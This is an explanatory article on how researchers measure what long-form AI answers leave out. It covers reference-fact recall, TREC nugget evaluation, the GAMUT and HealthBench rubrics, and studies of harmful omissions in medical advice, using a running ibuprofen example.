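F1@K is most useful for comparing answers of similar length to similar questions, as long as researchers publish K with it. Amatya and colleagues recommend also reporting the number of claims and how often each model declined to answer, and using scores that account for relevance. Even then, a low recall shows only that an answer has few supported claims. Dejl and colleagues object that it doesn't identify the missing facts. If the writer of A saw a recall of 8/12, they would know to add four more claims, but not that one should be about kidney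 disease.

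## Can an answer be compared with a list of facts drawn from sources?

A list of reference facts can show which facts an answer lacks, which a target number of claims cannot do. Compiling such a list by hand for every question is slow, so several research groups have tried to automate it. Jafari and colleagues designed software that builds the list from documents, ranks the facts by importance and checks which of them an answer covers.

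### From documents to a score

The software first searches for documents relevant to the question, using Wikipedia for biographies and Google for a broader set of factual questions. A language model then reads the documents one passage at a time and writes out the facts as short statements that make sense on their own. Different passages often contain the same fact, so the software groups similar statements and keeps one from each group.

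Next, an LLM judge (a language model that grades or checks text) rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and again for salience. Relevance is how directly the fact helps to answer the question, and salience is how central it is to the topic. The software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

importance = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4

The numbers α and β set how much each rating counts. If both are 1, a fact with top ratings has an importance of 2 and a fact with bottom ratings has an importance of 0. The software ranks the facts and keeps either a fixed number of them or all those above a cut-off.

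It then splits the answer into claims, and the judge decides whether they cover each fact on the list. The judge is instructed to count a fact as covered only if a careful reader who had only the claims would be confident that it was true. Several claims can together cover one fact.

Plain recall counts every fact on the list equally, while weighted recall counts each one by its importance, w. For a list of n facts, with c equal to 1 for a covered fact and 0 for a missing one,

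weighted recall = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Both ibuprofen answers have an unweighted recall of 0.5. If each of the four warnings has a weight of 1 and each of the six optional facts a weight of 0.25, the weights add up to 5.5. A covers one warning and four optional facts, so its weighted recall is 2/5.5, or 0.36. B covers all four warnings and one optional fact, so its weighted recall is 4.25/5.5, or 0.77. A's writer can also use the list to see what to add, starting with the three missing warnings.

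### Do models do better on precision than on recall?

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 prompts from LongFact and 200 from LongForm, a set of prompts that a language model wrote to fit existing documents. They conclude that current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. The table shows their results with every reference fact weighted equally.

| Model | Biographies: precision / recall | LongFact: precision / recall | LongForm: precision / recall |
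|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% / 5.0% | 35.9% / 30.3% | 22.7% / 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% / 9.9% | 34.4% / 31.8% | 27.7% / 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3% / 3.0% | 36.5% / 34.7% | 20.1% / 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% / 4.8% | 35.5% / 37.9% | 20.7% / 6.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% / 9.1% | 38.6% / 42.6% | 33.4% / 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% / 10.9% | 28.6% / 44.4% | 24.5% / 8.3% |

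The conclusion holds for all six models on biographies and LongForm. On LongFact, though, Mistral, GPT-4o mini and Gemini have higher recall than precision, and so do the six models on average, at about 37% against 35%. (The paper's text also credits GPT-4o mini with an F1 of 44.4% on LongFact. The table in the paper gives 36.8%, and 44.4% is Gemini's recall.)

The two percentages may not be comparable, because each depends on choices unrelated to the model. The judge checks claims only against the documents retrieved for the question, so a true claim that those documents don't mention lowers precision. Claims that the documents neither supported nor contradicted were the largest group for every model on every dataset. This probably explains part of the very low precision on biographies. Amatya and colleagues, whose software ran a web search for each claim, found a precision of about 35%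 for biographies by an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 8% here. That comparison is only rough, because the two studies may have covered different people and used different criteria.

Recall depends on the length of the list, and these lists are short. They average 11.4 facts for biographies, 7.4 for LongFact and 10.2 for LongForm. On LongFact, Gemini made about eight claims per reference fact, or roughly 60 per answer. Its precision was 28.6%, so the documents supported about 17 of those claims, more than twice the number of facts on the list. The other five models also made more supported claims than the list had facts, yet none covered even half of the list. Some of those claims must overlap, but the documents evidently contained a good deal that was not on the list. A longer list could raise or lower recall.

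Length alone doesn't explain which models had high recall. On LongFact, GPT-4o mini's recall came within two percentage points of Gemini's, even though it made about 38 claims per answer and Gemini made 60. It also had the highest precision of the six models.

Jafari and colleagues also measured recall for the most important fact on each list, for the top five, and for the whole list. They found that models cover a few highly important facts fairly well and are less reliable on the rest. This is somewhat reassuring, because a missing minor detail usually matters less. But an LLM judge decided which facts were important, and the paper doesn't report a comparison with human ratings.

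### Other places to get a list

Four other methods get their lists from elsewhere. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a fact-checking method and FactRBench, a set of 1,096 questions with reference facts. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues, 2025) proposes ICAT, which uses a list of topics instead of facts. Dejl and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied the source texts. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) takes lists from existing datasets and concentrates on matching answers to them.

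| Method | Source of the list | Length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Documents retrieved for the question | 7 to 11 facts on average |
| FactRBench | Verified claims from four models' answers, or upvoted answers on Reddit | About 71 facts from each model's answer, or 64 from each Reddit answer |
| ICAT | Aspects that people listed for a search query, or that a model generates | Up to 7 aspects from people, or up to 10 from a model |
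| Dejl and colleagues | Texts supplied with the question | Depends on the texts |
| LongRecall | Answers in existing datasets | About 11 to 15 facts per question |

FactRBench shows how much the source of the facts can matter. Liu and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B to 649 questions that people had put to chatbots, and used the claims that a web search supported as the facts. The other 447 questions came from four Reddit forums, including AskHistorians, and their facts came from human answers with more than 35 upvotes.

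GPT-4o had a recall of 77.1% on the lists from models and 16.5% on the lists from Reddit, while its precision fell only from 85.1% to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues warn that the 77.1% may be inflated because GPT-4o helped to write those lists. But even if a quarter of each list came from GPT-4o and it covered all of that quarter, it would have covered about 70% of the rest, still far above 16.5%. Mistral 123B didn't contribute to any list, and its recall fell almost as far, from 67.3% to 16.6%. Liu and colleagues think recall fell because human answers are much more diverse than those of language models. The questions also differ, which may explain part of the drop.

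The ranking also changed. Mistral 24B was nearly 16 percentage points behind GPT-4o on the lists from models but one point ahead on the lists from Reddit. A list compiled from models' answers mostly measures whether an answer resembles what other models write, and it can't be used to detect a missing warning if all of those models left it out. Upvotes show only that readers liked an answer, so some of the 64 facts from Reddit may be asides that no other answer needs.

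### Aspects instead of facts

Samarinas and colleagues start from a question about the health effects of coffee. An answer that covers alertness and protection against certain diseases, but not anxiety or disturbed sleep, could be accurate throughout and still mislead. ICAT therefore lists the aspects of a question that an answer should address. The coverage score is the share of those aspects that at least one supported claim addresses:

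coverage = aspects addressed by supported claims ÷ all listed aspects

Unsupported claims receive no credit, so a writer can't raise coverage by inventing a risk. The final score combines coverage and precision, with an adjustable weight for coverage. With equal weights, it is the harmonic mean of the two.

In the manual version, people supply the aspects and mark which ones each document covers. The aspects come from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search engines. A claim gets credit for every aspect covered by the first document that supports it, even if the claim concerns only one of them. In the automatic versions, a language model assigns aspects to claims directly, and in the fully automatic one it also generates the aspects. Samarinas and colleagues report a relatively strong correlation with human judgements.

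This approach suits questions where the main danger is a one-sided answer, but it works less well when the omissions all fall under one aspect. Suppose the aspects for the ibuprofen question are whether it works, who should be careful, how to take it, what forms it comes in and what the alternatives are. Answer A addresses four of the five, because its warning about stomach ulcers is enough for "who should be careful". B addresses three, since it mentions neither gels nor paracetamol. With equal weights, A would score 0.89 and B 0.75, even though B has all four warnings and A has only one. Splitting "who should be careful" into four aspects would reverse the order, but the list of aspects would then be close to a list of facts.

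### How accurate are the coverage decisions?

Even a perfect list is useless if the software can't identify which facts an answer covers. Dejl and colleagues compared three ways to identify them, all using language models.

The first method splits the answer and the sources into short statements and checks whether one statement in a pair implies the other. This takes a lot of computing, since an answer with 20 statements and sources with 60 would need 5,940 comparisons. The second turns the texts into questions, answers each question from every source and from the answer under test, and compares the replies. The third gives a model the question, the sources and the answer in one prompt and asks it to list what the answer covers and what it misses.

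The researchers tested these methods on questions whose sources disagree. One question was whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. One passage from Wikipedia says it does, another says it doesn't, and the answer being tested says only yes. The single-prompt method correctly listed one covered statement and two missing ones, both from the passage that says no. The question-based method also found the conflict, but it marked the answer down for not mentioning Windows 11, which the question didn't ask about.

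Dejl and colleagues checked 50 outputs of each method by hand and found that 88% were fully correct for the single prompt, 66% for the question-based method and 48% for the pairwise method. One bad statement was enough to fail an output. The pairwise method often went wrong because it compared statements without their context, while the question-based method tended to miss relevant statements or list the same one twice.

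In a larger automatic test on two datasets, the best single-prompt version gave scores consistent with the known labels 85% of the time, and the best question-based version did so 81% of the time. The test is fairly coarse because any score between 0 and 1 counted as correct when an answer used only one of two conflicting passages, so 0.05 and 0.95 were treated the same. It shows that the methods can usually detect when an answer omits one side of a dispute, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.7 means the answer contains 70% of what it should.

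Dejl and colleagues then had five models answer 500 questions from Reddit, with three web pages supplied for each question. The same answers from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.83 with the single prompt and 0.71 with the question-based method, which divides the sources into more facts. That 12-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst models on either measure. Both scores are far above the recall that Jafari and colleagues found, but these models were given the sources and told to be comprehensive.

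Ardestani and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about single prompts. Their method, LongRecall, first searches the answer for claims that share words with a reference fact and uses a language model to check whether any of them imply the fact. If none do, it searches for claims with a similar meaning and repeats the check. The table gives F1 scores for deciding which facts an answer covers. A high score means that a method finds most of the real matches and accepts few false ones.

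| Matching method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording only | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Single prompt (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall (Qwen 2.5 32B) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The answers in QAMPARI and RoMQA are lists of names, such as film directors, while those in ExpertQA are paragraphs on specialist subjects. Matching by wording works acceptably for names but fails almost completely for paragraphs. With the single prompt, Gemini often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to something in the answer, which made answers look more complete than they were.

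The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Dejl and colleagues got their best single-prompt results with Llama 4, a stronger model, and their hand check used pairs of short passages. With longer texts, they too saw the single prompt fail to match statements that meant the same thing in different words. The choice of model also affected the single prompt much more than the question-based method. A current model might do better than either study suggests, but anyone using a single prompt on long lists would need to test it first.

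LongRecall's scores have a weakness, because the labels treated as correct came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 80 pairs from each of two datasets. Agreement was 0.87 on QAMPARI and 0.82 on ExpertQA, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another about as often.

Some of the disagreements have no obvious right answer. One reference fact placed the town of Pittston in Luzerne County, and the generated answer described the location correctly but didn't name the county. The human annotators accepted the match and the models rejected it.

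### Facts that never reach the list

A search can miss the document with the most important warning. Suppose it finds pages about ibuprofen that don't mention kidney disease or pregnancy. The list then has eight facts. A covers five and B covers three, so A has the higher unweighted recall. B still has the higher weighted recall, but its lead shrinks from 41 percentage points to 7.

The model can also omit a warning when it extracts facts from the documents. Jafari and colleagues instructed it to choose facts that offer new insights or something unusual, and to "avoid general statements that apply to many things". That may be sensible for a biography, but a model that followed the instructions closely could leave out the warning that people with kidney disease should ask a doctor before taking a medicine, because that warning applies to many medicines.

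Sometimes a fact is listed without its caveat. Liu and colleagues give an example from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking program. An answer about gold said that the price could fall by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE recorded only that the price could fall by that much. People who checked 451 statements extracted by SAFE found that about 13% were incomplete, and half of those were missing a condition. In a separate set of answers, chosen because such problems were common in them, restoring the missing context changed the verdict on a quarter of the corrected statements, often from supported to contradicted.

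The study examined claims taken from answers, but the same loss can happen when software takes facts from sources. If "people in late pregnancy should avoid it unless a doctor advises it" becomes "people should avoid it unless a doctor advises it", the list contains a false fact, and correct answers about ibuprofen lose credit. VeriFact uses three models to look for incomplete statements and then rewrites them. In a test on difficult answers, 22.5% of its statements were still incomplete after rewriting, compared with 56.7% for SAFE, as judged by GPT-4o.

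### When the sources repeat one side

Merging duplicates stops a claim copied by ten websites from counting ten times, but it doesn't make the sources balanced. For a question about a food supplement, a search might return nine favourable pages and one report of a large trial that found no benefit, from which the software extracts 20 favourable facts and one unfavourable one. An answer that gives all 20 and omits the trial has a recall of 95%. Even if the trial's finding is given four times the weight of any other fact, recall is still 83%.

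The result is worse if the search misses the trial altogether, because an answer can then omit the trial and still have perfect recall. Mentioning it gains nothing and may lower precision, since the judge checks claims against the same favourable pages and finds no support for it there.

Sources can also be wrong. Dejl and colleagues point out that their scores may penalize a model for leaving out misinformation, and they advise using only trustworthy texts. Jafari and colleagues instruct the coverage judge to assume that every reference fact is true, so an answer has to repeat any mistakes taken from web pages to count as complete. Liu and colleagues avoid some of this problem by checking the models' claims against a web search before adding them to the list.

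### Mismatched wording

Software may fail to match a fact on the reference list with the same fact in an answer. Ardestani and colleagues describe an answer that credits the film 8½ to "Il Maestro", a nickname for Federico Fellini. A program that searches for his name won't find it. A program can also make a false match, as when an answer mentions "Bergman Jr." and the program takes this for his father, Ingmar Bergman.

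Such errors don't always cancel out. Suppose a judge misses 10% of the facts that an answer covers and wrongly accepts 10% of those it doesn't. An answer with a true recall of 50% still scores 50%, but one with a true recall of 5% scores 14%, because it leaves out many more facts that the judge can wrongly accept. A lenient judge therefore distorts low scores, like those for the biographies, the most. In 50 difficult cases from each dataset, LongRecall with Gemini wrongly accepted a match 28% of the time. With Qwen, it did so between 6% and 14% of the time but rejected more of the valid matches.

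Splitting the answer into claims can also cause a mismatch. Jafari and colleagues used VeriScore's claim extractor, which could skip warnings phrased as advice. If it skipped all the advice in both answers, weighted recall would fall from 0.77 to 0.36 for B and from 0.36 to 0.27 for A, shrinking B's lead from 0.41 to 0.09. FactRBench avoids this problem by giving the checking model the whole answer.

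### Who decides the weights?

Weighted recall ranks B above A only if the warnings weigh more than the optional facts. If each warning has weight w and each optional fact weight v, then

- weighted recall of A = (w + 4v) / (4w + 6v)
- weighted recall of B = (4w + v) / (4w + 6v)

B's lead is 3(w − v)/(4w + 6v), so B scores higher when w is greater than v, and A scores higher when w is smaller. The weights of 1 and 0.25 correspond to a judge that gives every warning 5 for both relevance and salience and every optional fact 2 for both. A different judge might decide that someone with a sore knee mainly wants to know how much to take and how often. If it gave the practical facts 5 for both and the warnings 3 for both, A would score 0.56 and B 0.38.

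Neither set of ratings is a factual error, because the judge is given the question and the facts but no information about the person asking, who may or may not have kidney disease. The two ratings also overlap more than the formula suggests. Jafari and colleagues describe salience as a fact's importance to the topic, but the instructions to the judge define it as importance for answering the question, compared with the other statements provided. A fact's weight can therefore change if the search returns different facts alongside it.

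## How do people decide which missing facts matter?

Either ibuprofen answer can score higher, depending on which facts a language model rates as important. Instead, people can write the list of facts, or at least check it, and decide which ones are essential. Researchers have judged answers this way since the early 2000s.

### Vital and okay nuggets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a series of tests for search engines. Its early question-answering tests asked only for short facts, which an assessor could mark right or wrong. But a question such as "What is mold?" or "Who is Colin Powell?" needs several facts, and an answer may contain only some of them. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) tested a method for such questions on eight systems and 25 questions.

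For each question, an assessor read all the systems' answers and a definition by the person who wrote the question, then listed the relevant facts as "nuggets". A nugget is a fact specific enough for an assessor to decide whether an answer contains it. The assessor then marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good definition must include them. Later work calls the rest "okay". For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the vital nuggets were his work as an actor, his accident and his treatment, while his autobiography and his two kinds of activism were not vital.

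Recall counts only the vital nuggets. One system's answer said that Reeve was an actor and mentioned his accident and his work as a spokesman. The first two facts were among the three vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3. His work as a spokesman was not vital, so including it didn't affect recall.

Precision was harder, because assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer. Voorhees asks how many there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". She used length instead. An answer gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contains, whether vital or not. Its precision (P) is 1 if it stays within the allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by its length. The final score combines precision with recall (R):

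F = 26PR / (25P + R)

This formula treats recall as five times as important as precision, a value that Voorhees calls arbitrary.

The method clearly separates the two ibuprofen answers. If the four warnings are labeled vital and the six practical facts okay, A has a recall of 1/4 and B has a recall of 4/4. Each answer contains five nuggets, so if neither is longer than 500 characters, A scores 0.26 and B scores 1.0. B gets full marks despite omitting five of the ten facts because all five are labeled okay.

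NIST adopted definition questions as one of three question types in the main task of that year's full evaluation, according to its *Proceedings*.

### Can a language model write the nuggets?

TREC revived the method in 2024 for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for documents and a language model writes an answer from them. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used this evaluation to test how much of the assessors' work a language model could do. The questions came from people's Bing searches, and answers could be up to 400 words long.

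NIST's assessors fully judged 45 sets of answers to 56 questions. They wrote the nuggets themselves for 20 questions, taking about two and a half hours per question, and edited a draft by GPT-4o for the other 36, taking about an hour per question. In the fully automatic version, GPT-4o wrote the nuggets, labelled them vital or okay, and decided which ones each answer contained. The main score was the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully contained.

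Pradeep and colleagues measured how well rankings of systems agreed using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between the automatic scores and those based on edited lists, τ was 0.887, which means the rankings agreed on about 94% of pairs if there were no ties. With the lists that people had written from scratch, τ was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. Part of this drop probably comes from having fewer questions, since τ also fell to 0.826 on a 20-question subset of the edited lists.

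Agreement was much weaker on individual questions. With the edited lists, τ averaged 0.490 per question, so the two methods disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic version is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. When people kept control of the list and GPT-4o only decided which nuggets each answer contained, the average rose to 0.662. So it helps to have people choose the facts, even if software does the matching.

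People were also more selective than GPT-4o about what they called vital. On the same questions, their lists had about 14 nuggets, eight or nine of them vital, while GPT-4o's had about 18, with 12 or 13 vital. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the evaluation, prints one of the automatic lists, for a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. In that list, the fact that rulers traded slaves for textiles and ironware is "vital", but the fact that they grew wealthy from the trade is only "okay". Two of the nine vital nuggets say nearly the same thing: that rulers waged wars to capture slaves, and that they captured slaves in raids and wars. An answer that leaves out those wars therefore loses credit twice.

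### Five kinds of item

A list of required facts doesn't suit a question with many acceptable answers. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* tries to solve this problem with GAMUT, a test from Meta. Its 1,813 questions are ones a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, such as what a dish is and how to make it. For each question, the paper first describes how a good answer is structured, then converts that description into separate checks, because LLM judges are more consistent when they apply simple checks one at a time.

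The description consists of five kinds of item.

| Item | What the answer needs | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | One fact, such as the name of the dish | One |
| Strict list | Every item, such as the core ingredients | One per item |
| Flexible list | Enough items from a pool, such as dishes that use a certain ingredient | One or two minimum numbers, plus extra credit for more |
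| Process | Steps in the right order, such as how an object reached its modern form | One per step, plus one or two for the order |
| Relationship | A link or contrast, such as how one option compares with another | One for the related thing, plus one per aspect of the link |

A list or process can also have a general point that isn't in any single item. For example, if a dish can contain various red meats, the general point is that it nearly always contains some red meat.

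Each item belongs to one of three tiers. "Answer-critical" items are necessary for a correct answer, "valuable" items noticeably improve it, and "context" items provide helpful background. Checks usually have the same tier as their item, but checks for optional steps or extra examples are one tier lower.

### "Name at least two of these"

Suppose a question asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, and the authors find seven. If they required all seven, an answer that named two would score 2/7, or 29%, even though the person may have wanted only two examples. If they required only the two best-known dishes, an answer that named two others would score zero.

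GAMUT turns the pool into one answer-critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven valuable checks, one for each dish. An answer that names any two dishes passes the critical check, and naming more earns extra credit. For pools of more than seven items, GAMUT uses higher minimums instead of a check for each item, so that a long list of minor examples doesn't dominate the score. Flexible lists appear in 86% of the questions.

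The method still depends on the pool. An answer that named two correct dishes missing from the pool would fail the critical check.

Requiring a minimum number of items also works only if the items are interchangeable. "Name at least two of these warnings" would be a poor check for the ibuprofen question, because a warning about kidney disease doesn't help somebody who takes blood thinners. Those warnings belong on a strict list. The rubric's writer therefore has to decide both how important the items are and whether one can substitute for another.

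### Turning checks into a score

An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each check. The score for a tier is

(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

Suppose an answer meets three checks, partly meets one, misses one and contradicts one. Its score for that tier is (3 + 0.5 − 2)/(3 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 1.5/7, or 0.21. If it had left out the contradicted point instead of getting it wrong, the score would be 3.5/6, or 0.58. A contradiction lowers the score much more than an omission because it subtracts two from the numerator and counts as two checks in the denominator.

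This discourages guessing. If the writer of that answer got the last point right, the score would be 4.5/6, or 0.75. Including it therefore raises the expected score only if it is more than 69% likely to be right. With F1@K, when an answer is below the target number of claims, adding one can be worthwhile even if it is more likely to be wrong than right.

The final score gives the answer-critical tier a weight of 0.6, the valuable tier 0.3 and context 0.1. An answer that covers all the critical content and nothing else scores 0.6, which the paper treats as roughly a pass. Because the weights are fixed, a long list of background facts can't outweigh a few essential ones.

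In the ibuprofen example, the four warnings would be answer-critical and the six practical facts valuable. No facts fall in the context tier, so its weight goes to the other two tiers. If they share it in proportion, A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.72. Under this formula, unlike Voorhees's, A gains some credit for its practical advice and B loses some for leaving most of it out.

### What 14 models left out

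Meta's researchers tested 14 models, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. The table shows six of these models, with the share of all checks that each one met, missed or contradicted. Each model partly met the rest.

| Model | Score | Met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 55.2% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 45.3% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 52.1% | 30.5% | 5.9% |
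| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 39.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.4% | 39.8% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 14.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

Each of the 14 models missed at least four times as many checks as it contradicted. This ratio probably understates how common errors were, because a false statement counts only if it conflicts with a check. Many of the missed checks were also minor, since on average fewer than six of a question's 15 checks are answer-critical.

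The penalty for contradictions noticeably affects scores. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B met almost the same share of checks, but Qwen scored nearly ten percentage points lower, mainly because it contradicted about twice as many.

Models leave out some content because they fail to recognise the object in the picture. When the researchers named the object in the questions and removed the check for identifying it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%, and most other models gained 10 to 20 percentage points. Models that usually write short answers are also likely to score lower.

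### Doctors' criteria

HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, grades answers about health using criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not say. An answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

If each ibuprofen warning were worth 8 points and each practical fact 2, the maximum would be 44. A would earn 16 points (36%) and B would earn 34 (77%). If B also wrongly stated that ibuprofen is safe for people allergic to aspirin, and a criterion deducted 9 points for this, its score would fall to 57%. But someone has to anticipate a mistake to write a criterion for it.

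Researchers have since used the criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They applied 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per question, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. They defined completeness as what physicians expect in a reply to a patient, including key steps, caveats and symptoms that need urgent attention. They used GPT-4.1 as the grader because their staff had no clinical expertise and couldn't have graded that many criteria by hand.

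### How many harmful errors are omissions?

The points assigned to a criterion are somebody's estimate of how much it matters. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) bases its weights on the harm that could follow if a doctor acted on the advice. It uses 100 real cases in which a general doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, and 1,000 variants with altered details.

For each case, physicians listed many things a doctor might do, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Specialists then rated how far the benefits of each action outweighed its harms, and how severe the harm could be. Each of the 4,249 actions received three ratings. An omission here is an appropriate action that the advice leaves out.

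Wu and colleagues' main comparison covered 20 language models and four AI tools built for doctors. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. These figures describe the harm that could result if somebody followed the advice exactly, not actual harm to patients. The share of omissions also depends on how many appropriate and inappropriate actions the physicians listed.

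Asking for more complete recommendations helped the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse. In a separate trial, 101 physicians did better with AI assistance than without, but they often left out useful recommendations the AI had made.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately from harm from commission. All six models it tested averaged higher for omissions (0.79 to 2.28) than for commission (0.09 to 0.61). Claude Opus, one of the six models, assigned these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the specialists' ratings. Still, both studies indicate that omissions can be the larger source of harm in medical advice.

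### How far do experts agree?

In Voorhees's pilot, two assessors independently wrote a list for each question and judged the answers against it. Every system scored higher on the second assessor's lists, by up to 0.11, but only two systems with nearly equal scores swapped places in the ranking. As in the 2024 evaluation, differences between lists matter less when researchers average over many questions than when somebody wants to know whether one particular answer left out something important.

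Wu and colleagues found that specialists' ratings agreed for 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. They counted ratings as agreeing if they were no more than two points apart. The figure seems to leave out actions of uncertain value, on which disagreement is most likely.

Agreement looks lower in HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. They judged that answers met the criteria 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random with that pass rate would disagree about 35% of the time. HealthBench's own figures for agreement between physicians range from 55% to 75%, probably because those figures give more weight to the rarer failures.

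Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Most of the variation depended on the particular case. The physicians were deciding whether an answer met a criterion that someone else had already chosen, not rating importance, so the study shows that people can disagree even after the criteria are set.

Written instructions can make ratings of importance more consistent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), language models graded facts missing from clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral. Without written definitions of the grades, the results were unstable, and of 52 omissions one model graded as supporting, another graded 37 as critical. Definitions made the grades more stable. In a small comparison with clinicians, 25 of 32 grades matched exactly and the rest were one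 step apart. The grading also became harsher with definitions, and one model's share of critical omissions rose from 51% to 64%. Consistent grades may therefore still depend on how the definitions are worded.

Another approach is to count every fact equally. In *DOCLENS*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for clinical notes, using reference facts from a human-written note. They argue that every piece of information in medical records is essential. That is more plausible for a record than for an answer to a patient, because the note's writer has already decided what belongs in it. But counting facts equally gives a missing drug allergy no more weight than any other missing detail.

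### Items that the authors forget

An assessor can only list facts that come to mind or appear in the available material. In Voorhees's pilot, that material was the systems' answers and one person's definition. If a system's answer included an important fact that the assessor left off the list, the answer received no credit for it and could lose precision for the extra length.

Meta's researchers tried hard to avoid gaps in GAMUT. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web, drafted each rubric, checked it for incomplete lists and then researched the question again from scratch. A small in-house team revised the result in two rounds, with another automatic pass in between. The researchers had found that ordinary annotators couldn't improve on the model's drafts. A second round of automatic refinement before the human revision changed little, which may mean few gaps remained, or only that the same model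 couldn't find them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions and rubrics, judged the answers and came first. The researchers tested whether it favoured its own answers as a judge, and apparently it didn't, since Claude Opus 4.8 also gave it 58.7%. But both judges used rubrics that Gemini had drafted. If Gemini tends to include the same facts in its rubrics and its answers, it has an advantage that wouldn't show up when the judge changes. The human revisions may have reduced this advantage, but nobody has measured it. Testing the models on rubrics people wrote without seeing a draft would give a better idea of its size.

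### A different reading of the question

People often ask vague questions. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues quote several from the 2024 evaluation, including "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast". The question leaves out the country, the types of cancer and the place being compared. An assessor who took it to be about pollution in the eastern United States might list industrial chemicals as vital. Someone who questioned whether rates really are higher, or attributed the difference to age and screening, could write a good answer that missed most of the list.

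Missing information also makes it harder for experts to agree. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13% of cases with no uncertainty and 13% of cases where only the medical evidence was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest writing test questions with fewer gaps, although they found that ambiguity and missing context explain only about 3% of the disagreement. Clearer questions would also be less like the ones people ask.

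A list can allow for more than one good answer. Wu and colleagues mark some actions as acceptable alternatives to others, and *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends giving credit for a different route if it covers the same necessary decisions. This helps only with alternatives that the list's authors recognise as valid.

Sometimes the best reply is a question. Someone who asks about ibuprofen for a sore knee might be better served if the model first asked what other medicines they take. That reply would score zero if it were graded against a list of ten facts about ibuprofen. HealthBench has criteria for whether an answer seeks missing context, but physicians disagreed on them in 30% of cases, the highest rate among its seven groups of criteria.

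## How often do human raters notice what is missing?

A list of vital facts reveals only the omissions its author thought of, and most people who judge an answer don't have a list. To measure how often they notice gaps as they read, researchers have to know beforehand what is missing. Few have managed this, and the clearest results come from medicine.

### Four flawed replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 patient messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI-written reply, which the physicians could edit before sending. Four of the replies had a serious flaw.

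| Flaw in the reply | Kind | Physicians who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | Commission error | About 13 of 20 |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Commission error | About 13 of 20 |
| Nothing about urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | About 13 of 20 |
| Nothing about signs of ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in a child | Omission | 15 of 20 |

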